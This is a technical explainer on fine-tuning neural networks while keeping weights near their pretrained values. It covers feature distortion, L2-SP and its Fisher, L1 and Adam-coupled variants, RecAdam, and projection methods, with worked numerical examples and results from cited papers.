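# Regularizing fine-tuned weights toward their pretrained values

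## Fine-tuning, features and tests on shifted data

Regularization toward pretrained weights is a family of techniques for fine-tuning a neural network on a new task while keeping its parameters close to their pretrained values. Researchers use it because ordinary fine-tuning often makes the network better on data like its new training data but worse on data for the same task that look different, such as drawings instead of photographs.

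### Networks, features and fine-tuning

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers, called weights, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. During training, a loss function measures how wrong the network's predictions are on a batch of examples. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the training algorithm moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets the length of the step.

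The lower layers of an image classifier turn an image into a list of numbers, called features. The last layer, or head, takes a weighted sum of the features for each class, and the class with the largest sum is the prediction. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write this as f(x) = vᵀg_B(x), where B is the weights of the lower layers, g_B(x) is the features of the input x, and v is the head. The features are learned in training rather than specified by hand, and those learned from a large and varied collection of images tend to be useful for tasks that nobody had in mind at the time.

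Usually, someone with a lot of data and computing power pretrains a network, producing the pretrained weights θ0. Someone else then fine-tunes it by continuing the training from θ0 on a new task, with a smaller dataset and a narrower purpose. If the new task has different classes, the old head is normally replaced with a new one that has random weights. Vanilla fine-tuning then trains all the weights, old and new, without regularizing them toward θ0. Starting from pretrained weights can improve accuracy substantially. Kumar and colleagues cite a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, whose accuracy on the small-image dataset CIFAR-10 rises from 94% to 98% with pretraining.

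### Familiar and shifted test data

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on the same task with data from another source, in another style or under other conditions. A pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 has an ID accuracy of 98%, but its OOD accuracy is 82% on STL, a different collection of photographs with nearly the same classes.

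Three test beds recur in work on keeping fine-tuned weights close to their pretrained values. One is DomainNet, which Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018) built for *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*. It has about 0.6 million images of 345 categories of common objects in six styles, or domains: real photographs, sketches, paintings, clipart, infographics and "quickdraw". For the first five, they searched for each category and domain together in image search engines ("aeroplane painting"). Twenty annotators then spent around 2,500 hours removing mismatches, which left 423,500 of 1.2 million images. The quickdraw images were drawn by players of an online drawing game.

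Researchers fine-tune on one DomainNet domain and test on others, but they choose different domains. Tian, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Trainable Projected Gradient Method for Robust Fine-tuning*, trained on real photographs and tested on sketches, paintings, infographics and clipart, leaving out quickdraw. Kumar and colleagues used a smaller version of the dataset, training on sketches and testing on photographs, clipart and paintings. "DomainNet OOD" averages from different papers may therefore measure quite different things.

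ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, comes with a set of variants that serve only for testing:

- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh test set whose collectors tried to replicate the original closely.
- ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that earlier classifiers tended to get wrong.
- ImageNet-R shows the objects as paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions.
- ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches.

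Papers also differ in how they evaluate on the ImageNet variants. Tian and colleagues count V2 as ID because the shift is so slight, while Kumar and colleagues count it as OOD. Tian and colleagues also let the network choose among all 1,000 classes on A and R, whereas earlier papers restricted the choice to 200, so Tian and colleagues' scores on those two sets are lower. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, point out that R and Sketch share some images, so gains on both are not fully independent evidence.

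The remaining test bed, PASCAL-Context, is for semantic segmentation, in which the network assigns a class to each pixel rather than to the whole image. Researchers fine-tune on clean photographs and then test on photographs degraded by fog, blur, noise or a change of brightness, which leaves the objects and correct labels unchanged. This shift is milder than the one from photographs to sketches, and closer to what a car's camera might record.

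### What fine-tuning does to accuracy

A low OOD score does not by itself show that fine-tuning did harm, because sketches may be harder to classify than photographs. The score has to be compared with the pretrained network's score before fine-tuning, but most pretrained networks can't be scored because they lack a head for the new classes.

CLIP is an exception. It consists of an image network and a text network, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs to predict which text belongs to which image. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how to make a classifier out of it without further training. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of an apple", and the text network turns each caption into a list of numbers. The image network turns the picture into a list of the same length. The prediction is the class whose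 caption list has the largest inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) with the picture's list. The caption lists, stacked together, form a ready-made head. This method is called zero-shot classification because it uses no labelled examples of the new task.

Tian and colleagues report the accuracy of a CLIP vision transformer before and after vanilla fine-tuning on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 67.7% to 84.2% on ImageNet itself, from 61.4% to 75.1% on ImageNet-V2, and from 45.5% to 48.9% on ImageNet-Sketch. It fell from 56.8% to 46.5% on ImageNet-R and from 30.6% to 26.5% on ImageNet-A. Average accuracy over three shifted sets, R, A and Sketch, fell by almost four points.

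For networks without a zero-shot head, fine-tuning can be compared with linear probing, which freezes every layer below the head and trains only the head on the new task. This preserves the pretrained features but prevents the network from adapting them. Kumar and colleagues compared linear probing with vanilla fine-tuning on ten distribution shifts. On average, fine-tuning had higher ID accuracy (85.1% against 82.9%) but lower OOD accuracy (59.3% against 66.2%). The exceptions to the OOD result were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, where the shifted data closely replicate the originals.

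The effect of fine-tuning on accuracy under shift varies widely between pretrained networks. Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned many of them on one ImageNet variant at a time and measured the average change in accuracy on the other variants. Vanilla fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1.3 points for a vision transformer pretrained only on ImageNet, but lowered it by 38 points for the same architecture starting from OpenAI's CLIP weights. Every network in the main comparison was trained with the same learning rate for ten passes through the data, so part of that drop may be due to settings that suit CLIP weights badly. Still, the pattern makes some sense, because the networks that were most robust before fine-tuning had the most robustness to lose.

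### The feature-distortion account

Kumar and colleagues offer an explanation, which they prove for a network of two linear layers. In a small example, each input has two coordinates, the network has a single feature, and the head is a single number v. The true rule is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂. The pretrained feature is x₁ + x₂, so its weights are B = (1, 1), and a head of v = 2 gives the right answer everywhere. All the fine-tuning data lie on the first axis, so x₂ is always zero.

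Linear probing finds v = 2 and gives the right output for every input, including those absent from the training data. When fine-tuning starts from v = 0, the second weight in B never changes, because its gradient contains the factor x₂, which is zero in the training data. The first weight, b₁, grows together with v. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 1, and training ends when the product of b₁ and v reaches 2, at about b₁ = 1.60 and v = 1.25. The network then fits every training example perfectly, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 1.25 instead of 2. Fine-tuning has scaled up the feature only along the training direction, so the final value of v is correct only for inputs in that direction.

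More generally, for a linear network vᵀBx trained with squared error, each training example x with label y contributes −2(y − vᵀBx)·v·xᵀ to the gradient for B. Because every term ends in xᵀ, the update leaves Bu unchanged for any direction u perpendicular to all the training inputs and changes features only within the span of those inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Below, the term covers any change in pretrained features during fine-tuning that harms accuracy on inputs unlike the fine-tuning data. The head v is applied to both the changed and unchanged features, but it adjusts to the changed ones.

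Fine-tuning damages the pretrained features because the head starts far from a good solution and the features change while it moves there. Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the OOD error that applies at every moment of training and grows with the misalignment between the starting head and the ideal one. If the pretrained features are good enough for the bound to be informative, no stopping time avoids the problem. People often attribute the damage to a random head's large initial errors, which send large gradients into the lower layers. That can happen, but the proof doesn't depend on it. The result holds even for infinitesimally small steps, and for a head that starts at zero, in which case the first gradient into the lower layers is exactly zero because v multiplies it.

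Results from real networks partly support this. Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate using the OOD test data, which gave fine-tuning an unfair advantage, but fine-tuning still averaged only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. On Living-17, an animal-recognition task whose shifted test set contains other species of the same animals, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The difference has the predicted sign but is small, whereas in the theory some features move and others don't move at all.

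The account holds only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large, as the same experiments confirm. With older, weaker pretrained weights, fine-tuning beat linear probing on the shifted Living-17 images by 71% to 66%. Fine-tuning also did better on CIFAR-10.1, a near-copy of CIFAR-10, by 92.3% to 82.7%.

Linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT) aims to avoid the problems caused by a head that starts in a bad position. It trains the head alone first, then all the weights. The head starts the second phase near a good position, so the features change less. According to *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024), the larger weights of a probed head also reduce this change.

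Two results suggest that the head's initialization does not fully explain the harm done by fine-tuning. In the ImageNet run by Tian and colleagues, the head started as CLIP's zero-shot classifier, yet accuracy on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R still fell. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, studied a small nonlinear network that has to learn one new feature in addition to those it already has. They measured distortion by refitting only the fine-tuned network's output weights to data from the pretraining task and checking how much error remained. In their simulation, vanilla fine-tuning distorted the old features from the start. LP-FT only delayed the distortion, because a head fitted before the network learns the new feature has to change afterward.

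### A preference for staying close

Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) argued in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks* that fine-tuning assumes the pretrained features are useful, but retains them only by starting from the pretrained weights and stopping early, before the network fits the new data too closely. Regularization can add an explicit preference for staying near those weights, θ0. L2-SP adds a penalty that grows with the distance from θ0, while projection methods set a hard limit on that distance.

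Distance here normally means the Euclidean norm of the difference between the new and old weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If a layer has two weights and fine-tuning moves them from (1, 2) to (4, 6), the differences are 3 and 4, and the distance is √(9 + 16) = 5. One can compute it for a single layer or for the whole network. In the toy case above, the feature layer moved from (1, 1) to (1.60, 1), a distance of 0.60.

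Keeping weights close to their pretrained values is an indirect way to preserve the network's behaviour on inputs that are unavailable during fine-tuning. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that methods which preserve weights, features or raw outputs do not always improve OOD accuracy across architectures, and suggests that preserving these may be a poor proxy for preserving that behaviour.

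Researchers keep fine-tuned weights close to θ0 for three different purposes, using nearly the same formulas. Li and colleagues wanted to improve accuracy on the new task. With only a few dozen labelled images per class, a network whose weights can move freely will overfit, and staying close to θ0 narrows the search. A second purpose is to preserve accuracy on old tasks. In lifelong learning, one network learns a series of tasks and must avoid catastrophic forgetting, the loss of what it learned on earlier ones. Elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method, addresses this by penalizing movement most in the weights that mattered most for the old task. Tian and colleagues wanted to improve OOD accuracy on the new task.

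Accuracy on the fine-tuning task, retention of pretrained knowledge and accuracy on shifted data are different measures, and success on one is weak evidence of success on the others. A dog-breed classifier can forget what it learned about kitchens and cathedrals without losing accuracy on dogs. It can also score well on held-out photographs of dogs and fail on drawings of them.

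## L2-SP: a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights

L2-SP adds a term to the fine-tuning loss that grows with the squared distance between the current and pretrained weights. Li and colleagues recommended it in 2018 as the standard baseline for fine-tuning, and later papers either build on it or compare against it.

### The penalty and its gradient step

If L(θ) is the loss on the new task, L2-SP minimizes

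L(θ) + (α/2)‖θ − θ0‖²

where ‖θ − θ0‖² is the squared Euclidean distance and α sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 0 the penalty vanishes. As α grows without limit, the pretrained layers can no longer move and only the head learns, which is linear probing. L2-SP therefore covers the range between vanilla fine-tuning and linear probing.

A new head has no pretrained values to return to. Li and colleagues therefore split the weights into those shared with the pretrained network, θ_S, and the new ones, θ_N, and penalized them separately:

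(α/2)‖θ_S − θ0_S‖² + (β/2)‖θ_N‖²

The β term is ordinary weight decay, which pulls the head toward zero.

For the shared weights, the gradient of the penalty is α(θ − θ0), so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η is

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) − ηα(θ − θ0)

Each step follows the task gradient and also removes a fraction ηα of the deviation from θ0, which is one thousandth when η = 0.01 and α = 0.1. At that rate, a weight that received no gradient from the task would keep only about 0.25% of its deviation after 6,000 steps. The pull toward θ0 is proportional to the distance, so it is weak near θ0, and a strong enough task gradient can always overcome it.

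The penalty can also be read as a prior belief about the weights. The usual classification loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct labels. Minimizing the sum of this loss and the L2-SP penalty gives the most probable weights under the prior belief that each weight follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on its pretrained value, with variance 1/α. A large α expresses confidence that good weights for the new task lie close to the old ones. Training code usually averages the loss over the n training examples, in which case the variance is 1/(nα), so the same α expresses a stronger belief on a larger dataset.

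Weight decay is the same penalty with zero in place of θ0. It is reasonable for a network that starts from small random weights, but Li and colleagues argue that it is inconsistent in fine-tuning because it pulls the weights away from their pretrained values.

Shrinking parameters toward a chosen value is older than deep learning. Li and colleagues relate L2-SP to Stein shrinkage, which improves statistical estimates by pulling them toward a reference value and works best when that value is close to the truth. In 2006, Chelba and Acero used a similar penalty to adapt a maximum-entropy model that capitalizes text, and others later did the same for support vector machines. Those models had fixed features, and the penalty pulled a new classifier toward an old one. L2-SP pulls the layers that compute the features toward their pretrained values, while the classifier is trained from scratch.

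### Which weights move

Li and colleagues analyse the effect of the penalty by approximating the task loss with a quadratic function. Let θ* be the weights that minimize L alone. Near θ*,

L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in the space of weights. The eigenvalue λ of each one is the curvature in that direction, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from θ*.

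At the minimum of the penalized loss the gradient is zero, so H(θ − θ*) + α(θ − θ0) = 0. Along a single eigenvector this becomes an equation between ordinary numbers, λ(θ − θ*) + α(θ − θ0) = 0, with the solution

θ = λ/(λ + α) · θ* + α/(λ + α) · θ0

The result is a weighted average of the task optimum and the pretrained value. Suppose the pretrained weights are (0, 0), the optimum is (1, 1), the curvatures along the two axes are 10 and 0.1, and α = 1. The first weight ends at 10/11 (about 0.91) and the second at 0.1/1.1 (about 0.09). The first has a large effect on the task loss and moves almost all the way to its optimum. The second has little effect, and leaving it near its pretrained value raises the loss by only 0.04. The curvature of the loss on the new data determines how far each weight moves, so nobody has to specify in advance which weights may move.

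Weight decay and L2-SP give very different results when the pretrained weights are not zero. Shifting both points in the example by 3 puts the pretrained weights at (3, 3) and the optimum at (4, 4). L2-SP gives (3.91, 3.09), while weight decay of the same strength gives (3.64, 0.36). Weight decay pulls the second weight far from both its pretrained value and its optimum because the new data barely constrain it. Such a weight may still matter for inputs absent from the fine-tuning data.

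The two-layer network from the account of feature distortion shows how L2-SP could help on shifted data. After vanilla fine-tuning, its output for the input (0, 1) was 1.25 instead of 2. With L2-SP on the features and no decay on the head, the loss and penalty are both zero at the pretrained feature weights, (1, 1), and a head of 2, where the network is right for every input. This is the minimum for any positive α, but with a small α, training first fits the data and then drifts slowly toward that point, so early stopping would end training before it gets there. Decay on the head moves the minimum away from that point, since a smaller head requires larger features. If both penalties are very weak and α is ten times β, the minimum has a first feature weight of about 1.22 and a head of about 1.64, so the output for (0, 1) is about 1.64.

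Li and colleagues call their assumptions highly simplifying, and real networks do not fully meet them. The quadratic approximation also holds only near θ*, which may be far from θ0.

### Other measures of distance

Li and colleagues also tried penalties that keep some weights exactly at their pretrained values. One of them, L1-SP, sums the absolute differences instead of the squares, so the penalty is α‖θ_S − θ0_S‖₁. Its pull is equally strong at every distance, so a weight leaves its pretrained value only if the task gradient there is larger than α. In the example that starts from (0, 0), the task gradients at the start have sizes 10 and 0.1. With α = 1, the first weight moves to 0.9 and the second stays at exactly 0.

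Group-Lasso-SP applies this idea to groups of weights. Each group holds the weights of one convolution kernel, a small filter that responds to a pattern wherever it occurs in the image. The penalty sums each group's unsquared Euclidean distance from its pretrained values, multiplied by the square root of the group's size. It can therefore keep some filters entirely fixed while others move.

The remaining variant, L2-SP-Fisher, comes from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the lifelong-learning method of Kirkpatrick and colleagues. EWC starts from the loss on the old task. If pretraining has reached a minimum of that loss, its gradient at θ0 is zero, and a small change in the weights raises it by about ½(θ − θ0)ᵀH₀(θ − θ0), where H₀ is the Hessian of the old loss. This matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, far too many to compute, so EWC keeps only the diagonal and approximates it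 with the Fisher information F_j of each weight:

(α/2) Σ_j F_j(θ_j − θ0_j)²

To estimate F_j, one runs old-task inputs through the pretrained network and averages the squared derivative of its log-probabilities with respect to weight j. A large F_j means that a small change in the weight alters the old-task predictions a lot, so the penalty for moving that weight is larger.

Estimating F_j requires data from the old task, which developers fine-tuning a language model often don't have. In *Recall and Learn*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020) replaced every F_j with the same constant, which turns the formula back into L2-SP. L2-SP is thus EWC under the assumption that every pretrained weight matters equally to the old task. That assumption is very unlikely to be true, so one might expect the Fisher version to work better.

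### The 2018 experiments

Li and colleagues fine-tuned ResNets pretrained on either ImageNet or Places 365, a large collection of scene photographs. The four target settings were indoor scenes (MIT Indoors 67), dog breeds (Stanford Dogs 120), and general objects (Caltech 256) with either 30 or 60 training images per class. They trained for 9,000 steps of 64 images, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which adds a running average of past steps to each new one. They chose the strengths α and β by cross-validation. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, using networks pretrained on Places 365 for indoor scenes and on ImageNet for the rest.

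| Target | Training images per class | Weight decay | L2-SP | L2-SP-Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Indoors 67 | 80 | 79.6 | 84.2 | 84.0 |
| Stanford Dogs 120 | 100 | 81.4 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Caltech 256 | 30 | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| Caltech 256 | 60 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 86.0 |

L2-SP beat weight decay in every setting, by 1.1 to 4.6 points. The standard deviations over five runs were at most 0.5 points, but every run used the same training images, so these figures exclude the variation from sampling different ones. On Caltech 256, the gain was larger with 30 images per class than with 60, as one would expect if the penalty mainly prevents overfitting. On Foods 101, a much larger dataset of food photographs, L2-SP raised accuracy only from 86.7% to 87.1%. In semantic segmentation of street scenes, it raised mean overlap with the correct regions from 68.1% to 68.7% for a ResNet and from 72.0%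 to 73.2% for DeepLab, a network designed for segmentation.

The Fisher version performed no better than plain L2-SP on the new task. Li and colleagues think this is because the Fisher information measures which weights matter to the old task, whereas this comparison used only accuracy on the new one. The Fisher version did retain slightly more accuracy on the old task, which fits this explanation. The 2018 results show that such penalties can suit transfer to small target datasets, although Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found that plain SGD learned new tasks better than EWC did.

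The L1 and group-lasso penalties did worse than L2-SP, and on Caltech 256 with 60 images per class, starting from Places 365, they also did worse than weight decay. These results are weak evidence about whether freezing individual weights or filters is a good idea, because the gradients of both penalties jump at θ0, where training starts, and SGD handles such jumps badly. Li and colleagues also tried an algorithm designed for such penalties, with poor results. They finally smoothed out the jumps, but some instability remained.

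In experiments with a ResNet-101, freezing the first layers considerably improved fine-tuning with weight decay on Stanford Dogs and on Caltech 256 with 30 images per class. L2-SP with no frozen layers was still better than weight decay with any number of frozen layers, and freezing layers under L2-SP helped little. L2-SP also avoids the search for the best number of layers to freeze. It adds less than 1% to the arithmetic of a training step, but requires keeping a copy of the pretrained weights in memory.

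### A penalty and a pull under Adam

SGD applies the same learning rate to every weight. People usually fine-tune language models with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size to each weight. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. Ignoring minor corrections, it then changes the weight by −η·m/√v.

L2-SP can be implemented in two ways with Adam. A coupled implementation puts the penalty into the loss, so α(θ − θ0) enters Adam's averages m and v together with the task gradient. A decoupled implementation keeps the penalty out of these averages and changes the weights directly by −ηα(θ − θ0) at each step. The two are identical under plain SGD but differ under Adam, because the coupled version divides the penalty's gradient by √v.

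If two weights are both 0.1 from their pretrained values and α = 0.1, the gradient of the penalty is 0.01 for each. Suppose √v is 1 for the first weight and 0.02 for the second. In units of the learning rate, the coupled pull is then 0.01 on the first and 0.5 on the second, while the decoupled pull is 0.01 on both.

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (2017) describes this effect for ordinary weight decay. Under Adam, an L2 penalty regularizes weights with large gradients less than direct decay would. The decoupled form, which applies the decay directly, became the optimizer AdamW. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), an L2 penalty and direct decay are not equivalent even under SGD with momentum, the optimizer Li and colleagues used.

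The two implementations also converge to different weights. With the coupled penalty, the weights stop moving when α(θ − θ0) cancels the task gradient, as in the quadratic analysis. With the decoupled pull, they stop when α(θ − θ0) cancels the task gradient divided by √v, which amounts to a penalty of strength α√v on each weight. The decoupled version therefore penalizes weights more strongly if their gradients are large or noisy. It resembles the Fisher variant in that respect, except that its weighting comes from the new task.

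Papers that report results for "L2-SP" may thus have run different algorithms. Tian, Huang and Kira (2024), in *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, define L2-SP as a penalty in the loss, but their pseudocode pulls the weights directly toward their pretrained values after the Adam step. In an appendix, they compare this with what they call the original version, which measures the deviation before the Adam step. The only difference is that their version multiplies the Adam step by 1 − ηα. With the learning rate of 0.00002 from their experiments and α = 0.1, that shortens the step by two parts in a million. Both versions are decoupled, so the appendix doesn't address the much larger difference between a penalty in the loss and a direct pull.

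The pseudocode also doesn't fit one of their own results. At the same settings, a direct pull would remove two millionths of the deviation per step, or less than a fifth of it over 100,000 steps. Yet Tian, Huang and Kira report that α = 0.1 reduced the final deviation of a CLIP network from 0.59 to 0.03. That experiment probably used a coupled penalty or scaled the pull in some other way.

### Language models

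Chen and colleagues chose the decoupled form for RecAdam, their version of Adam for fine-tuning language models, so that the penalty would act equally on all weights. They also changed the balance between the penalty and the task during training. Their loss is

s(t)·L(θ) + (1 − s(t))·(γ/2)‖θ − θ0‖²

where s(t) rises along an S-shaped curve from near 0 to near 1. Training begins with almost nothing but the penalty and ends with almost nothing but the task. The final weights are therefore close to θ0 only to the extent that training stops before they drift away.

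Chen and colleagues tested RecAdam on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, with five random seeds per result. For the 12-layer language model BERT-base, the average of the median scores rose from 83.2 with vanilla fine-tuning to 84.3 with RecAdam. Most of the gain came from the four tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples, where the average rose from 77.0 to 78.7. On the larger tasks, it rose from 89.5 to 89.9. For ALBERT-xxlarge, a stronger model, the overall average rose from 89.5 to 90.2. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because Chen and colleagues chose the best of 20 settings of the curve s(t) and reported scores on development sets, while vanilla fine-tuning has no such settings.

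In the main RecAdam experiments, the networks started from random weights, and the pretrained weights were used only in the penalty. This did slightly better than starting from the pretrained weights, scoring 78.7 against 78.3 on the four smaller tasks. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to a larger search space. But they set γ to 5,000, which at their learning rate of 0.00002 would remove a tenth of the deviation at each early step, leaving almost nothing of the random start after 100 such steps. (Their printed algorithm omits the learning rate from this term, but the weights would then far overshoot θ0.) Grachten and Chacón combined random starting weights with the L2-SP penalty in 2017 and concluded that the combination behaved much like training from scratch, so the strong early pull seems essential.

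*AdaptSum* (2021) applies RecAdam before fine-tuning, during a second round of pretraining that prepares BART, a text-generating model, for summarization in a new domain. RecAdam suits this partly because it needs no data from the first round.

### Targets that the pretrained features fit badly

In the quadratic analysis, the penalty raises the task loss along a direction of curvature λ by ½λ(α/(λ + α))²(θ* − θ0)², where θ* is the task optimum and θ0 the pretrained value. This increase grows with the square of the distance between them, so a penalty strength that suits a closely related task may raise the loss substantially on a distant one.

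In the 2018 experiments, L2-SP beat weight decay even when the source and target tasks were mismatched, such as when a network pretrained on scenes was fine-tuned to classify dog breeds. But most of the targets were close to at least one of the sources. The images in Stanford Dogs even come from ImageNet, so staying close to a network pretrained on ImageNet was bound to work well there.

*Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (Li, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) extended the comparison to images of birds, cars, flowers and aircraft, and searched over the same learning rates and strengths for both penalties. *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification* (Plested, Shen and Gedeon, 2021) used Inception v4, another convolutional network, and included a dataset of textures labeled with adjectives instead of object names. The table shows how many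 points of accuracy each paper gained or lost by replacing weight decay with L2-SP.

| Target | ResNet, 2018 | ResNet, 2020 | Inception v4, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | +4.6 | +1.2 | |
| Dogs | +3.7 | +2.9 | |
| Caltech 256, 30 per class | +2.0 | | +0.8 |
| Caltech 256, 60 per class | +1.1 | +0.5 | |
| Textures | | | +1.0 |
| Cars | | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Flowers | | +0.4 | |
| Birds | | +0.2 | |
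| Aircraft | | −0.3 | −0.5 |

The smaller gain on indoor scenes in 2020 is partly due to the source, which was ImageNet instead of Places 365.

Li, Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that penalties of this kind may not generalize to dissimilar targets, but their results support a weaker claim. L2-SP was worse only on aircraft. Its gains on the other three new targets were half a point or less, which could be noise, since the paper reports no spread over repeated runs.

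A more serious objection is that the advantage of L2-SP on similar targets might come from smaller steps relative to the size of the weights. Many image networks use batch normalization, which rescales a layer's output so that multiplying its weights by a constant doesn't change the network's predictions. The effect of a step in such a layer therefore depends on its size relative to the weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, which makes each step count for more, whereas L2-SP keeps their size fairly stable. A lower learning rate with ordinary weight decay could achieve the same advantage.

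The evidence is mixed on whether L2-SP still beats weight decay when the learning rate and momentum are well tuned. The search in the 2020 comparison included low learning rates, and L2-SP kept its lead of 2.9 points on dogs. But Li, Chaudhari and colleagues, in separate experiments with weight decay alone, trained for longer and also varied momentum. Their default settings gave an error of 17.2% on dogs. Turning momentum off, which has about the same effect as dividing the learning rate by ten, cut this to 11.0%, and the best settings reached 9.8%, compared with 13.9% for L2-SP in the direct comparison. These results show that the learning rate and momentum can matter more than the choice of penalty, so a lead over a badly tuned baseline is little evidence for L2-SP. They don't show that weight decay is better, because the networks and training lengths differed and L2-SP never received the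 same search.

Plested and colleagues found that L2-SP lowered accuracy on cars and aircraft even with the weakest penalty they list, α = 0.0001. They write that L2-SP did worse on the targets chosen to differ from ImageNet, but accuracy on textures, one of those targets, rose from 77.3% to 78.3%, although the baseline's standard deviation was 0.7 points.

How well the pretrained features already suited the task predicted the effect of L2-SP better than visual similarity did. Plested and colleagues measured this by comparing a classifier on the frozen features with a network trained from scratch. The frozen features did better on textures (74.6% against 66.8%) and Caltech 256 (83.4% against 67.2%), and L2-SP helped on both. They did worse on cars (64.2% against 92.7%) and aircraft (59.9% against 88.8%), where L2-SP hurt performance. A standard measure of dataset similarity would have predicted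 the wrong outcome, because it rates aircraft as closer to ImageNet than textures are. With only four datasets, this is a rule of thumb at best.

Plested and colleagues also applied L2-SP to only the lower layers, whose features tend to be more general, and used ordinary weight decay on the upper ones. After they retuned the penalty strengths, this removed most of the drop in accuracy on cars (94.57%, against 94.59% with weight decay alone) and turned the drop on aircraft into a negligible gain (93.86% against 93.78%). Training the lower layers at a smaller learning rate than the upper ones, without L2-SP, gave the best results on both, 94.86% and 94.50%. This also limits how far the lower layers' weights move, while leaving the upper layers free to change.

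## A fixed cap on how far the weights may move

Projection methods replace the L2-SP penalty with a hard limit on the distance between the current and pretrained weights. Training proceeds as usual within the limit. If a step takes the weights past it, the algorithm moves them back to the limit.

### Projected gradient descent

The limit is called the projection radius, γ. The weights within distance γ of θ0 form a ball around it. In each iteration of projected gradient descent, the optimizer first takes an ordinary step on the task loss, which gives provisional weights θ̂. The algorithm then measures their deviation and, if it exceeds γ, scales it back to length γ:

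θ = θ0 + (θ̂ − θ0) / max(1, ‖θ̂ − θ0‖/γ)

Suppose γ = 2 and a step leaves a deviation of (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5/2 gives (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. A deviation of (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, so the divisor is 1 and the deviation stays the same. In both cases, the resulting weights are the Euclidean projection of θ̂ onto the ball, which is the point in the ball closest to θ̂.

The decoupled form of L2-SP also shrinks the deviation after each step, but always by the same small fraction, ηα. Projection shrinks the deviation only when a step takes the weights outside the ball, and then by just enough to bring them back to its edge. A strong task gradient can therefore move the weights far from their pretrained values despite the penalty, but not past the cap. However, a cap doesn't correct small, useless movements inside the ball, such as those caused by gradient noise.

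In the two-layer network used to explain feature distortion, capping the feature layer's movement at 0.2 and leaving the head uncapped stops the first feature weight at 1.2 instead of 1.60. The head then grows to about 1.67 to fit the training data, so the output for (0, 1) is 1.67, which is closer to the correct value of 2 than the 1.25 from vanilla fine-tuning. A cap above 0.61 would have no effect, and a cap of zero gives linear probing.

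### When a cap and a penalty agree

For a linear model with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, every penalty strength α has a matching radius γ that gives the same solution. In the earlier example with curvatures 10 and 0.1, L2-SP with α = 1 moved the weights from (0, 0) to (0.91, 0.09). That point is about 0.914 from the start, so a cap of 0.914 gives the same solution. At a solution on the edge of the ball, the downhill direction must point straight away from θ0, because otherwise moving along the edge would lower the loss. There, −∇L = α(θ − θ0) for some α, which is also the condition for a minimum of the L2-SP loss. The matching α depends on the data, so it can't be calculated from γ alone before training.

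This equivalence need not hold for deep networks. In *Distance-Based Regularisation of Deep Networks for Fine-Tuning*, Gouk, Hospedales and Pontil (2020) point out that it applies to weights that have converged, but people usually stop fine-tuning when accuracy levels off. When they fine-tuned networks with a distance penalty on photographs of pets, the training loss either kept falling or levelled off much later than accuracy did. A penalty enforces its implied limit only once the weights have converged, while projection enforces γ after every step. On the same dataset, many of the projected weight matrices ended exactly at the cap, but the penalty produced no such cluster.

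When the loss is not convex, a cap can also hold a weight at a distance from its pretrained value that no strength of L2-SP penalty would. Suppose that near a pretrained value of 0, the loss along some direction is −θ²/2, so it falls faster the further the weight moves. Adding the L2-SP penalty gives (α − 1)θ²/2, so the weight returns to 0 if α is above 1 and leaves the region if α is below 1. With a cap of 1 instead of the penalty, the weight settles at a distance of 1.

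The convergence theory for projected gradient descent assumes plain gradient steps followed by a Euclidean projection. Gouk and colleagues used Adam, and they acknowledge that combining it with projection is purely heuristic. The projection still keeps the weights within the cap with any optimizer.

### The MARS norm and its generalization bound

Gouk and colleagues also question the use of Euclidean distance. They propose the maximum absolute row sum, or MARS norm:

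‖W‖∞ = max_j Σ_i |W_ji|

Row j of a layer's matrix W contains the weights that produce the layer's j-th output. If every input lies between −1 and 1, the sum of the absolute values in row j is the largest value that output can reach before the nonlinear function is applied. For such inputs, the MARS distance from the pretrained matrix is therefore the most that fine-tuning the layer can change any one of these outputs.

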